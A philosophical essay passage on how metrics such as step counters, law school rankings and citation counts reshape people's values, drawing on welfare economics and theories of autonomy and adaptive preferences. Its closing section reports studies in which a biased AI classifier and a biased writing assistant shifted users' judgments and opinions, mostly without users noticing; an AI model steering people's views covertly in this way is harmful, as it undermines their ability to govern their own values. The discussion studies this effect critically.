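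Van de Poel's clearest example of the distinction is the contraceptive pill. When it reached the Netherlands in the early 1960s, conservative sexual norms still prevailed, although many people's private values had begun to shift. Family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the existing ones were unreliable and they did not want to add to the number of abortions. The pill was reliable, so prescribing it seemed acceptable or even desirable. It was also less embarrassing than a condom, because a woman could take it for medical reasons and did not have to use it at the time of sex. By 1976, 40 per cent of Dutch women were using it. Van de Poel thinks these features, together with the shift in private values between generations, explain why the pill contributed to a change that condoms, available since the Middle Ages, had not brought about.

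Readers can accept all of this and still disagree about the sexual revolution. Van de Poel says a change of values may be moral progress, moral regress or morally neutral, or people may not know enough to say. He thinks the explanation for a change has some bearing on which it is, because people's reasons for changing may turn out to be good or poor, but he doesn't think it settles the question. The same applies to metrics. An applicant who judges schools by rank because she has found that rank predicts the teaching she wants has a better reason than one who does so because numbers are easy to take in, but the co-evolution view fits both equally well.

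The view does defeat one criticism of metrics. A critic who objects to the walker's new standard only because a device caused it would have to object to nearly every standard anyone holds. She cannot appeal to a time before instruments, since the hide, which Porter contrasts with the acre, was a measure too. She has to explain what was good about the particular standard that the metric displaced. Nguyen tries to do this with his argument about fit, and MacIntyre with his argument about internal goods.

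The word "always" is probably too strong, though. Jane needed no instrument to rethink fairness, and people could tell a hot stone from a cold one long before they had thermoscopes. But the evidence supports the claim that standards without instruments have no special authority. For example, touch was often a less reliable guide to temperature than the thermometers that came later.

### What can a co-evolutionist call a bad change?

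People who accept the co-evolution view can still criticize a new standard if it fails to solve the problem people kept the old one to solve, or if it stops them from noticing that the problem is still there.

Van de Poel and Kudina allow that a value can fail, since they hold that whether it resolves a situation depends largely on the external world rather than on what people believe. A co-evolutionist can share Matthew Arnold's objection that payment by results passed children who couldn't really read, without appealing to a timeless ideal of education. People wanted schools to teach reading because those who can't read have trouble with letters, contracts and newspapers, and passing the examination did not remove that trouble.

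A defender of the new standard could reply that the problem has changed too. If the walker now thinks health means taking ten thousand steps, she solves the problem on most days. But according to van de Poel and Kudina, the unease that starts an inquiry does not depend on any value the person already holds. Her knee hurts and she gets out of breath on the stairs, whatever she thinks health is. Nguyen's boredom while he followed the journal rankings was the same kind of signal.

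These signals can fail to get through, however, and then the change is harder to correct. Danaher and Sætra point out that technology can hide moral harms that were once obvious, as when someone kills with an aerial drone instead of a hand-held weapon and sees less that might trouble her. A metric can have a similar but milder effect. When the walker sees that she has met her target, she may accept the pain in her knee as part of a good day rather than as a sign that something is wrong.

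A whole group can also fail to act on unease that every member feels. Van de Poel describes what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they privately reject because each believes the others approve of it and would punish anyone who broke it. Bicchieri's evidence includes surveys showing that, in most of the countries surveyed, female genital cutting is more common than support for it would suggest. Similarly, each member of a history department may doubt that citation counts show who does good work, but if nobody says so, no inquiry starts and new colleagues learn that the counts are the department's standard.

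Asking whether a standard still solves its problem works less well when people have different problems. Jane decided by herself that one slice was enough for Bob, and van de Poel and Kudina note that it would have made sense to involve him. Google's idea of privacy suited the people wearing the glasses. A ranking may likewise help an applicant choose between schools while a poor neighbourhood loses the law school that used to train its lawyers. Van de Poel and Kudina want inquiry to be collective, but their theory has no rule for weighing one person's unease against another's.

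### Is thermometry a fair model?

Physicists made progress in measuring temperature without an unquestionable starting point. They could not directly compare a thermometer with the true temperature, so Chang judges their progress by what he calls epistemic virtues, such as accuracy, consistency, scope and simplicity. People who disagree about health or education might hope to improve their standards in the same way.

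Physicists had an easier task in one respect, because what they measured did not respond to their opinions. Mercury freezes at the same temperature whichever thermometer a laboratory adopts. Law schools and their applicants respond to rankings, so two rankings may agree because one has already shaped the schools and the opinions the other relies on. Pouillet's result was convincing because air, alcohol and an electric current behave independently. Agreement among ten step counters would show only that they count steps consistently. A check comparable to Pouillet's would use signs of health that the walker isn't trying to improve, such as how she sleeps and whether she gets out of breath on the stairs. If these get better as her steps increase, she has some evidence that the count is a good guide.

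The physicists also largely agreed on what they wanted from a thermometer. A law school ranking does very well on simplicity, consistency and scope, since it covers every school in the same way. Someone who thinks those virtues matter most will call it progress, unlike someone who cares more about whether it suits a would-be immigration lawyer. Chang's method works best once people agree on which virtues matter, and that is usually what they disagree about when a metric changes a standard.

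There may be a deeper difference in what the words mean. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that the concept of temperature kept its identity through two radical changes of theory, while scientists discovered new features of it and gave it new definitions. If so, people came to understand the same thing better. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, an abstract for a 2018 philosophy of science conference, compares temperature with quality of life, which doctors try to measure by questionnaire, and concludes that researchers can standardize the meaning of the first but not of the second. Barnes's point about health, that a sprinter and a casual climber can rightly want different things from a knee, supports this. In such cases, people who settle on one scale may have agreed to ignore some of the differences between them, which can be worth doing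 but is not the same as agreeing on the boiling point of water.

Thermometry is still a useful comparison for contested values because the correction went both ways. Sensation gave people their first reason to trust thermoscopes, which then exposed errors of sensation. When thermometers disagreed, physicists changed the glass, the liquid or the method. Even two-way correction doesn't guarantee improvement. The NYU notes compare epistemic iteration with Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess and can fail if the first guess is bad. In value capture, however, the correction goes only one way, because the person adjusts to the metric and the metric doesn't change.

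## By whose standard can the change be judged?

People need some standard to judge whether a new standard is better than the old one, and the most obvious choices are the two being compared. A change usually looks like a loss by the old standard, because it took people away from what they used to value, and like a gain by the new one. The answer therefore depends largely on which standard the judge starts with.

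### A department in numbers

Suppose a university department rates its teaching and its citations out of ten and combines the two ratings into one score. Its old standard gives teaching a weight of 0.8 and citations 0.2. After years of reporting citations to the university, its members come to weight teaching at 0.3 and citations at 0.7. The department starts with 8 for teaching and 3 for citations, which gives a score of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0 by the old standard and 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5 by the new one. The table compares three possible outcomes for the department.

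| Teaching | Citations | Old standard | New standard | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 4.5 | – |
| 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.5 | Worse by the old, better by the new |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | Worse by both |
| 8.5 | 6 | 8.0 | 6.75 | Better by both |

We can judge the last two outcomes without choosing between the standards. A department that ends with 3 and 2 has failed even by the standard it adopted. Any compromise between the old and new weights gives the same verdicts.

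That the old and new standards agree shows that the department's results of 8.5 and 6 are better, but not that its new weights are, and members will use those weights to make their next decision. If they then trade 8.5 and 6 for 6 and 8, their score will rise from 6.75 to 7.4 by the new weights but fall from 8.0 to 6.4 by the old ones. Both standards may also leave out the same thing, such as whether staff help students who are in trouble.

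The outcome with 4 for teaching and 9 for citations remains in dispute. Under the new standard, a gain of about 0.43 points in citations makes up for each point lost in teaching, while under the old standard it takes 4. Moving to this outcome gains 1.5 points in citations for each point lost in teaching, which is enough under the new standard but not the old. The range of disputed trade-offs widens as the two sets of weights move apart, so unanimity settles fewer cases the more the standard has changed.

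The move lowers the department's score by 2 points on the old standard and raises it by 3 on the new one, but this is not a net gain of 1, because the two scores have no common unit. If the department had marked itself out of twenty instead of ten on the old standard, the loss would be 4, although nobody's values would be any different. To add the scores together, someone has to decide how much each standard counts, which is the point in dispute.

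### Economists and changing tastes

Economists face the same difficulty because they usually judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares preferences that change with the economy to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it is measuring. He thinks this problem is why economists held on for so long to the assumption that tastes are fixed. Milton Friedman defended the assumption as a division of labour, in which psychologists study how wants form and economists trace their consequences.

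The American economist Herbert Gintis attacked this division in the 1970s. According to Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, he claimed that the fundamental welfare theorems are false if the economy shapes people's preferences. One of these theorems is that, under certain conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. But people judge gains and losses by their preferences, which Gintis thought the economy had helped to form.

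Gintis also criticized John Stuart Mill, who cared about how people's preferences develop but thought that economic institutions had little effect on them. Gintis imagined a society that put spiritual growth first and left people to arrange their economic security informally. Its experts would probably conclude that a traditional, non-industrial society was ideal. Similarly, a ranking that helps applicants get into the law schools they want will look efficient to anyone who ignores its effect on what they want. Albert and Hahnel think that changing preferences weaken the theorems less than some pioneers believed, but make the failures of real economies look more disturbing.

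Von Weizsäcker wanted to keep judging by people's own preferences while admitting that these change. He began with a two-good model in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971) and returned to the problem in later papers. Suppose someone used to A prefers A to B, but would prefer B if she were used to B. He asks whether she could get from A to B in smaller steps, each of which she would approve with the tastes she had at the time. If she could, and no such steps lead back to A, he thinks B is in one sense better.

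The department shows how such a chain works. Suppose its weights shift towards citations as citations become a larger part of what it does.

| Step | Weights when it decides (teaching, citations) | Ratings before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | (8, 3) to (7.5, 5.5) | 7.0 to 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | (7.5, 5.5) to (6, 8) | 6.7 to 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.7 | (6, 8) to (4, 9) | 7.4 to 7.5 |

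Members approve each step by the standard they hold at the time. Yet they end at 4 and 9, which is worth 5.0 by their original standard instead of 7.0. They would have rejected this outcome if the university had proposed it at the start.

### When approved steps cannot run in a circle

A chain of approved steps cannot measure progress if it can lead back to where it began, since people would then have approved every step and gained nothing. Von Weizsäcker's main result is that, under certain assumptions, no such chain can return to its start if tastes are biased towards what people already have. That is, someone who prefers *y* when she is used to *x* must still prefer *y* once she is used to it. For example, if she prefers Paris while living in Berlin, she must not prefer Berlin after moving to Paris. He calls such preferences adaptive, a word philosophers use more broadly for preferences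 people form by adjusting to the options they have.

In a short version of the argument, he supposes that a single scale could measure how well off someone is, and that any option is worth most to her when she is used to it. Each approved step moves her up the scale, and getting used to the new option then moves her further up or leaves her where she is. Since she rises at every step, she can't return to her starting point.

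That version relies on a scale that compares different tastes, which is what the department lacked. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, did without the scale but simply assumed that chains do not run in a circle. The 2013 draft derives this from the bias, using several assumptions:

- Tastes depend only on what the person herself has consumed, and they settle down if her consumption stays the same.
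- Preferences are continuous, so a tiny change in an option or in someone's tastes does not reverse a clear preference.
- An option with more of every good is always better.
- Preferences are regular. With two goods, this means that if two different tastes each pick out the options that are exactly as good as *x*, the two sets have only *x* in common. With more goods, there is a further condition that people can replace a roundabout step with a more direct one.

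The bias is not enough without these assumptions. Von Weizsäcker gives an example of a person with three options. When she is used to A, she ranks them B, A, C from best to worst. When she is used to B, she ranks them C, B, A, and when she is used to C, she ranks them A, C, B. Each ranking is consistent and has the required bias, but she will approve a move from A to B, then from B to C, and then from C back to A.

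To get a complete ranking of the options, he also assumes that a person with a given budget ends up making the same purchases whatever her initial tastes. He can then construct a fixed ranking in which one option ranks above another exactly when a chain of approved steps leads from the lower option to the higher. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) makes the stronger claim that chains never run in a circle if and only if preferences have the bias.

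Other economists questioned how widely the original result applied. Robert Pollak returned to changing tastes in *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis* (1978), and Albert and Hahnel quote him as concluding that the method works "only in a narrow class of cases". Ahmad El-Safty argued that the method requires people to value each good whose appeal changes with habit separately from all the others. Albert and Hahnel accept both criticisms and attribute the limitations to von Weizsäcker's choice to model people who form habits without noticing. The later papers extend his result to any number of goods, but he says the full set of conditions under which it holds is not yet known.

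### Does a metric-driven change meet the assumptions?

The department in the chain meets them because it has two criteria, more of both is always better, and its weights move smoothly towards whatever it does more of. So it can go from 8 and 3 to 4 and 9 by approved steps, but it cannot return by approved steps.

A department that takes its weights from a published ranking may approve two changes in a row and end up where it started. Suppose the formula weights teaching at 0.3 and citations at 0.7, and the department moves, with its members' approval, from scores of 8 for teaching and 3 for citations to scores of 4 and 9. The publisher then changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. The members again adopt the formula as their own standard and approve of moving back. The theorem doesn't rule out such cases, which are central to value capture, because the members' standard follows the publisher's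 decisions and not their own history.

People may also lack the bias towards what they already have. Most schools in a ranking are not at the top, and a dean who adopts the ranking as her standard starts to think less of her own school. If the department adopts the new weights while it is still at 8 and 3, its members immediately prefer to be somewhere else. Von Weizsäcker (2005) calls tastes "anti-adaptive" when familiarity makes an option look worse, and says that chains of approved steps can then return to their starting point. A slow change fits his theory better, because the historian who spends twelve years writing for citations probably comes to like the sort of article that earns them.

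For some values, more is not always better. The step counter records every extra step as a gain, but a longer walk on a sore knee is a loss by the walker's old standard. Where a school ends up may well depend on where it started and what other schools do. If so, the ranking of options is less well supported.

Von Weizsäcker discusses people who are stuck in this way because small moves make them worse off, although a large move would make them better off in the end. He suspects that national health care systems are like this, since the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own. He also proposes that advertising may be illegitimate if it keeps people in a worse resting place that they would otherwise leave, as cigarette advertising may do to a smoker. The same test could apply to a law school ranking, which would fail if schools would return to their distinct missions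 without it and be better off there. But the test needs a way to tell which resting place is worse, and the theorem provides one only where its assumptions hold.

### Is the end of an approved path a better place?

Even where the assumptions hold, the economist Christoph Vanberg doubts that the result shows what is good for people. In his comment on the theory, *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, he points out that von Weizsäcker tacitly assumes people prefer a path of improvements to staying where they are, even if they know that their tastes will change on the way. Vanberg finds this plausible for learning the piano, but much less so for alcohol and tobacco. People can also prefer a path without judging its end better than its beginning. In the example, members of the department might agree to each small change and still deny, by their original standard,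 that the department has improved.

Vanberg also sees a danger of coercion. If the end of an approved path really is better, someone who refuses to move there directly must be mistaken, and a policy maker could impose it on her for her own good. A university could use this reasoning to force a department to 4 and 9, on the grounds that its members would have approved a slower route. Von Weizsäcker links preferences closely to free choice, and Vanberg replies that anyone who cares mainly about letting people choose does not need a single correct ranking.

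The theorem therefore gives an order in which people could approve a series of changes. People could also approve many slow declines step by step. A drinker may approve of each drink with the tastes he has that evening and never find a way back that he approves of.

### Choosing for a person with other values

Albert and Hahnel prefer to start from people who shape their own preferences on purpose and foresee the effects. A woman who buys a step counter because she wants to become someone who loves walking is at least trying to do this. But she still has to decide whether to rely on her current values or the ones she expects to have.

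The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes cannot foresee enough to make such a choice in the usual way. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all sincerely say they love it, but they judge by tastes they gained by becoming vampires. A human can't know what a vampire's life is like, and her preferences may not survive the change. Paul thinks having a first child can be like this, because it teaches parents something they could not have learned in advance and changes what they care about. She suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become.

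Metric-driven changes share the problem of the converts' testimony, as when colleagues in a department that values citations assure a newcomer that it is a good way to work. The rest of Paul's account fits these changes less well. A dean can visit a department that judges its work by citations, read that work and talk to people who have left. The walker can usually stop using her counter. Most such changes also happen without anyone deciding on them, so people don't ask whether they want to discover who they will become. Curiosity about that may be a good reason to have a child, but it would be an odd reason for a history department to start counting citations.

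In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that people should take account of their past, present and future values. In one of his examples, a woman has to choose between training as a police officer and as a conservation officer, knowing that either job is likely to change what she values. He proposes that she weight the value each option has for her at different times and add up the results. She may give more weight to future selves who have a lot in common with her, and she may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her sake.

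If the department's scales were comparable, this method would settle its dispute once the weights were chosen. The move to 4 and 9 loses 2 points by the old standard and gains 3 by the new. If the old standard gets a share *s* of the total weight, the combined change is 3(1 − *s*) − 2*s*, or 3 − 5*s*, so the move is a mistake only if *s* is more than 0.6. Pettigrew's method shows that the disagreement is about the weights, but the verdict still depends on who chooses them.

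Some ways of choosing the weights favour whichever standard is held longest. Suppose the department gives every year the same weight, has held the old standard for ten years and expects to hold the new one for thirty. The old standard then gets a quarter of the total weight, and the move counts as a gain of 1.75. Any captured group could justify its change this way if it expected to stay captured for long enough. Pettigrew's point about sacrifice is a partial remedy, since colleagues who gave up promotion to build a reputation for teaching have a claim that doesn't shrink as the years pass. But his method is for one person's life, and a department consists of different people over time. Its former teachers and future students may have claims on it even though they are not its past and future selves.

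### Transitions that make sense in one direction

Charles Taylor offers a way to compare two standards without a common scale. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, an essay that draws on MacIntyre, he argues that people can show that one view is better than another if moving to it removes a confusion, resolves a contradiction or takes in something they had overlooked. His example is Joe, who isn't sure that he loves Anne because he also resents her and assumes that nobody can love and resent the same person. When he sees that the two feelings can go together, his uncertainty ends. He has grounds for thinking he has learned something, and he could not describe going back to his confusion as a discovery.

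MacIntyre developed the idea for whole traditions of thought, first in a 1977 essay on crises in science and then in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He holds that a tradition in crisis, one that keeps failing by its own standards, needs a new account that solves the problems that had defeated it, explains why it could not solve them, and preserves some continuity with what its members believed. Galileo's successors could explain what Aristotle's followers had got wrong about motion and why it had seemed right to them, while Aristotle's followers could give no comparable account of Galileo.

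This test applies to the change of weights itself, whereas comparing scores shows only how the department's results look under each set of weights. It also requires more than endorsing the new standard on reflection, because the story must include an error that people could have recognized while they still held the old standard.

Some metric-driven changes pass. Suppose the department had always thought it taught well because its best students praised it. Then it starts recording how many students fail in their first year and finds that a third do. Its members come to see the progress of the weakest students as part of good teaching. Anyone who held the old standard cared whether students learned, and so would have seen the failures as a problem. Nor could members call it an improvement to forget about the failures again.

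In other cases, only giving up the metric makes sense as a gain. Nguyen could explain what had been wrong with following the journal rankings, but to describe adopting them as a gain, he would have to treat his curiosity as a mistake. The end of payment by results in English schools is similar, because its critics could use a standard that its designers shared to explain what the examination had missed.

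A single change can include both corruption and legitimate evolution. The walker learned something relevant to her old idea of health when her counter showed that she hardly moved on office days, but she learned nothing when she gave up swimming. The test works better on each part of the change than on her new standard as a whole.

It gives no answer when there is a good story for the change and a good story for its reverse. Suppose the historian says that she used to write for eight specialists and has learned to care whether anyone uses her work. If she had moved the other way, she might have said that she used to chase approval and had learned to care about the villagers. Both stories describe a real fault and explain why someone could miss it. The department's disputed move may be a similar case, if its research matters to many people and its teaching matters to a few hundred who have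 nowhere else to go.

MacIntyre's version has another gap, because it begins with a crisis in the old standard. Many metrics are introduced while the old standard is working tolerably well, because an auditor, a funder or a magazine wants a figure. There is then no failure to explain, which counts against any claim that the new standard is progress. But that does not make the change a loss unless someone can also explain why returning to the old standard would be a gain.

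The test also needs a narrator who knows both the old standard and the new one. Nguyen could compare two ways of doing philosophy because he had lived by each. When a standard changes because newcomers replace older members, as may be happening among lawyers, there may soon be nobody who has lived by both.

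## Does it matter whether people changed freely?

Once the people who knew the old standard have gone, nobody is well placed to compare it with the new one, but it may be easier to judge how the change came about. If the walker took up her new standard freely, many people would say it is her own business. Philosophers discuss this idea as autonomy, which roughly means governing oneself by one's own values. By this test, a change of standard is legitimate if people made it autonomously and a corruption if they did not.

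Philosophers disagree about what makes a value someone's own, and one case can illustrate their differences. Suppose a student volunteers at a legal-aid office when she is nineteen and decides to become an immigration lawyer. For the next four years she reads admissions forums most evenings. At twenty-three she has offers from two law schools. The twelfth-ranked school has a clinic where students work on real immigration cases, and the top-ranked school has no clinic. She accepts the top-ranked school's offer without comparing the courses. If the ranks had been reversed, she would have chosen the other school. She is perfectly happy with her choice.

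### Being at one with a desire

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who cannot resist the drug. One hates his craving and wishes he were moved by some other desire. The other is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have refused it. Later philosophers used this idea to build an account of autonomy in which a desire is a person's own if it fits with her higher-order desires.

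On Frankfurt's view, the applicant's desire for the top school is her own if she likes being ambitious and wants rank to guide her, but not if she wishes she could stop caring about the rankings. He held that what causes a person to identify with a desire is irrelevant to whether she acts freely, so it makes no difference how she came to want the top school.

On this account, an applicant who still feels a pang about the clinic is less autonomous than one who has forgotten it. That is awkward for anyone worried about metrics, because the account gives the least reason to object when the metric has taken over most completely. Nguyen points out that captured people can be wholehearted, like a capitalist who cares only about money. He describes them as simplified rather than divided against themselves. Their higher-order desires may also have the same source as their other desires. An applicant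 may have learned both to want rank and to be proud of wanting it from a forum whose members admire people who aim for the top. Gary Watson made the general form of this objection in 1975, arguing that higher-order desires are only more desires and have no special authority.

### Where the desire came from

In the 1970s, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin added a condition that he called procedural independence. A person's approval of her desire does not make it her own if that approval came from hypnosis, manipulation, coercive persuasion or similar means. Dworkin still allowed for plenty of influence from other people. For example, someone who decides after some thought to live by a monastery's rules can be autonomous while she obeys them.

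The applicant probably meets this condition. The magazine publishes its list and describes its method, and people on the forums argue in public. She could have stopped to think at any time in those four years. The conclusion that she meets it would change if highly ranked schools had paid people to pose as fellow applicants and praise the ranking.

Ordinary fraud in the rankings is different from a change in what applicants value. In 2011 the law schools of Villanova University and the University of Illinois admitted that they had reported inflated admissions figures for their students. An applicant who relied on those figures might have chosen the wrong school by her own criteria, but the fraud would not explain why she judged schools by rank.

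The appeal of numbers is harder to classify. If Nguyen is right that people take to metrics partly because numbers are easy to process, then something other than a good reason drew the applicant to the ranking. But nobody used that appeal to stop her thinking, and if every attraction of this kind undermined autonomy, few people would have come to love anything autonomously. Dworkin later moved away from judging autonomy one desire at a time. *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) treats it as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. On this view, the applicant is autonomous as long as she can still reconsider.

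In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman argues that whether a desire is autonomous depends on how it developed. Roughly, it is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. This holds only if nothing blocked her reflection and she did not deceive herself. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he instead requires that she be able to reflect on how she came by the desire without feeling alienated from it, as if it could not belong in an acceptable story of her life.

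The two versions can lead to different verdicts about the applicant. To apply the earlier version, we consider how she would have reacted at each stage of her four years on the forums as the desire grew. At nineteen she might well have resisted if she had known how she would end up, but no single evening gave her much to resist, just as no single step troubled the members of the department whose weights drifted towards citations. To apply the later version, we consider how she reacts at twenty-three when she looks back over the whole process. She may say that she grew up, or she may be dismayed that she stopped opening letters from any school outside the top ten.

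Christman's later version is the most useful of these accounts for someone who once had a different standard, because it directs her attention to the years in which the change happened. Its weakness is that she reviews the change using criteria she acquired during it. Someone who first learned about law schools from a ranked list has even less to go on, because she never had an earlier standard to give up.

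### When everyone's values come from other people

Mortimer, in a 2025 article in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, develops a challenge to all these accounts. People shape themselves, but the values that guide them go back to an upbringing they did not choose, so every layer of the self may rest on chance. An applicant who rejects the ranking because of what she learned at the legal-aid office is also relying on an accident, since the vacancy that summer might have been at another office.

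Feminist philosophers had already taken this kind of dependence as their starting point. In their view, autonomy cannot mean independence from other people, because parents, teachers and friends teach us to reflect and choose. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar gave the approach its usual name in their collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Relational accounts treat social shaping as normal, so it matters little that the applicant got her standard from a forum. The relationships she depends on may support or weaken her ability to govern herself.

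In Andrea Westlund's version, autonomy depends on whether a person is ready to answer for her commitments when others question them. Suppose the applicant's old supervisor asks why she is giving up the clinic. If she takes the question seriously, she is autonomous, even if she still gives it up. If she replies that the other school is ranked first and cannot see what more there is to discuss, her autonomy is in doubt. This test is especially useful for metrics because a rank is such an easy reason to give that someone can justify her choice to everyone she knows without thinking about it.

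Marina Oshana adds conditions on a person's circumstances, such as having real alternatives and not being under someone else's control. The applicant has two offers and nobody controls her, so she meets these conditions. A cousin whose uncle will pay her fees only at the top-ranked school does not, even if she wants to go there too. Serene Khader objects in "The Feminist Case against Relational Autonomy" (2020) that if good social conditions are part of autonomy, people who live under oppression lack it by definition, and others may then feel entitled to overrule them for their own good.

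### Why Nguyen put the autonomy argument aside

In an earlier, simpler version of his paper, Nguyen argued that value capture is harmful because it violates autonomy. He abandoned that argument after reading work on relational autonomy, especially by feminist critics of idealized pictures of the independent person. He needed a condition that would count the step counter as a threat to autonomy without condemning the ordinary ways people get their values from each other. Requiring people to originate their own values would rule out his love of jazz, which a friend taught him, but requiring only willing acceptance would be too weak, because the woman who buys a step counter in the hope that it will take over would meet that condition.

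Nguyen says he is undecided about autonomy and thinks a more refined argument may still be possible. He leaves open the idea that people have reason to want continuing, detailed control over what they value, beyond agreeing once to a package of values. His published argument avoids the question of autonomy by claiming that people do better with values they have tailored to themselves.

It also explains why he thinks consent settles so little. People who buy a Fitbit often know that it will motivate them, though he suspects that they may not see everything that follows from having their motives put in public, shared terms. Even a buyer who saw all of it would be like someone accepting a software licence, agreeing to terms she had no say in. Consent does affect what people can fairly complain about, since the buyer cannot claim that the manufacturer forced its standard on her. But she can still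 discover that the standard suits her badly.

People can also consent to a metric that later changes. Some philosophers argue that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if she relies on it as she would on memory. Nguyen suggests that a device can similarly hold part of someone's values, because a standard of evaluation is built into it. Suppose the manufacturer updates the step counter's software so that it ignores slow steps. The walker's idea of a good day then changes overnight, although she agreed only to the old way of counting. If she had kept the standard in her own head, it could not have changed without her changing her mind.

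John Owens and Alan Cribb discuss wearable trackers in "My Fitbit Thinks I Can Do Better!" (2019). According to Nguyen's summary, they distinguish procedural autonomy, which concerns how people deliberate (a broader sense than Dworkin's), from substantive autonomy, the ability to carry out what they decide. They think trackers may help people deliberate but cannot give them substantive autonomy, because a device cannot correct large social inequalities. For example, a tracker may show a cleaner with two jobs and no safe place to walk how little she exercises, but it cannot give her more time or a safer neighborhood.

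Nguyen replies that trackers also significantly undermine procedural autonomy. That seems to conflict with his decision not to base his argument on autonomy, unless he means only that people stop working out the details of their own values. If so, his opponents could agree and still say that someone who deliberately hands over that work is exercising her autonomy.

### Sour grapes

Some preferences look suspect because people formed them when they had few options. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, in which people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have because wanting it is painful. He contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately reshapes her desires. The woman who buys a step counter because she would like to be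 a keen walker is planning her character. Application capture is closer to what happened to the fox, because people slide into it.

Unlike the fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, the applicant wants the school that is hardest to get into, and she could have chosen the alternative. Elster holds that if a person was free to do something and free not to, necessity did not shape her wish to do it. The applicant's desire meets that criterion. The criterion is little help in judging most metrics, though, because they usually change how people rank their options without changing the options themselves.

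Whether people changed freely becomes relevant when institutions have followed a metric for so long that people have lost options. Suppose the applicant has a younger brother who also hopes to practise immigration law. By the time he applies, every school that would admit him has closed its clinic and spent the money on raising its rank. He tells himself that clinics were always a waste of time. Elster suggests a way to check such cases. People who changed their minds by learning from experience don't change back when their old options return, but people who merely adjusted to losing those options often do. If a clinic reopened and the brother's interest returned, he had dismissed clinics only because he couldn't have one, as the fox did with the grapes.

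Khader gives a different account of the problem in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Her cases include women who go hungry so that the men in the family can eat more. Such a woman may have thought hard about her situation and made the best bargain available, so Khader denies that her autonomy must be impaired. On her account, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she would probably give it up in better ones. The applicant's basic flourishing is not in danger. A closer case would be a warehouse worker who is proud of never falling below his hourly target and avoids drinking water so that he won't need the toilet. He may never have had a job that let him do otherwise.

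Khader and Nguyen agree that a preference can be a problem because of what it does to someone's life, however freely she holds it. But Khader's threshold is much higher, so a value would not count as a problem merely because it fits a person less well than one she might have worked out for herself.

Donald Bruckner's "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. People nearly always take account of what is possible when they form preferences. A climber who injures her shoulder and comes to love long-distance walking has adapted to her options, and it would be odd to tell her she is deceiving herself. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them, so his defence depends on how much weight that endorsement deserves.

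### Changes that nobody notices

The accounts so far mostly concern people who could describe their change of mind if asked. A recent dispute in *Philosophy & Technology* is over people who don't notice that their values have changed. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss professionals who rely on AI systems for advice. They think the loss of some abilities is harmless, as when a programmer who works well with an AI assistant gets worse at writing code alone. They worry more about people losing control over their values.

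They argue that a person can judge whether a new value fits her practical identity, meaning her most central commitments, only if she can notice that her values have shifted. Advice from AI systems can shift people's values and beliefs without their noticing, so if such shifts build up, people may end up with values that are not authentically theirs. They add that this damage is hard to repair, because someone whose values have changed may resist changing them back, whereas someone who has lost a skill can often recover it by doing without the system.

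For the second step they cite two experiments. In one, by Vicente and Matute, people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI system made more errors of the kind the system made than people without help. They went on making more errors in a second round without the system. In the other, by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when the assistant agreed with them, and 30 per cent when it disagreed.

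These results concern errors and opinions more than standards, and they cover a very short period. Buijsman and colleagues postulate that such shifts accumulate. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with large language models moved people's value priorities towards a personal focus, but only temporarily. The evidence also does not match the condition, which is that people could *in principle* become aware of the shift. Participants in both experiments could have learned of it from a single sentence of explanation. If the condition required people to notice at the time, much of an ordinary upbringing would fail it, because few people notice themselves acquiring their parents' ideas of good manners.

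The philosopher Ron Aboodi replied in *Inauthentic Value Shifts Induced by AI Decision–Support?* (2025). *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026) summarizes his reply as two objections. The first is that an inauthentic shift may be a problem if it results from manipulation but is not one in its own right. The second is that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) cultures.

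An earlier chapter by Aboodi and Shlomo Cohen helps explain why manipulation might matter so much. They argue that manipulation often disrespects a person's "deliberative project", her continuing efforts to run her life by the ideals, plans and policies she has committed herself to. This kind of disrespect requires someone who shows it, and a magazine that publishes a ranking is not obviously interfering with anybody's project. Some applicants have made rank part of their own projects.

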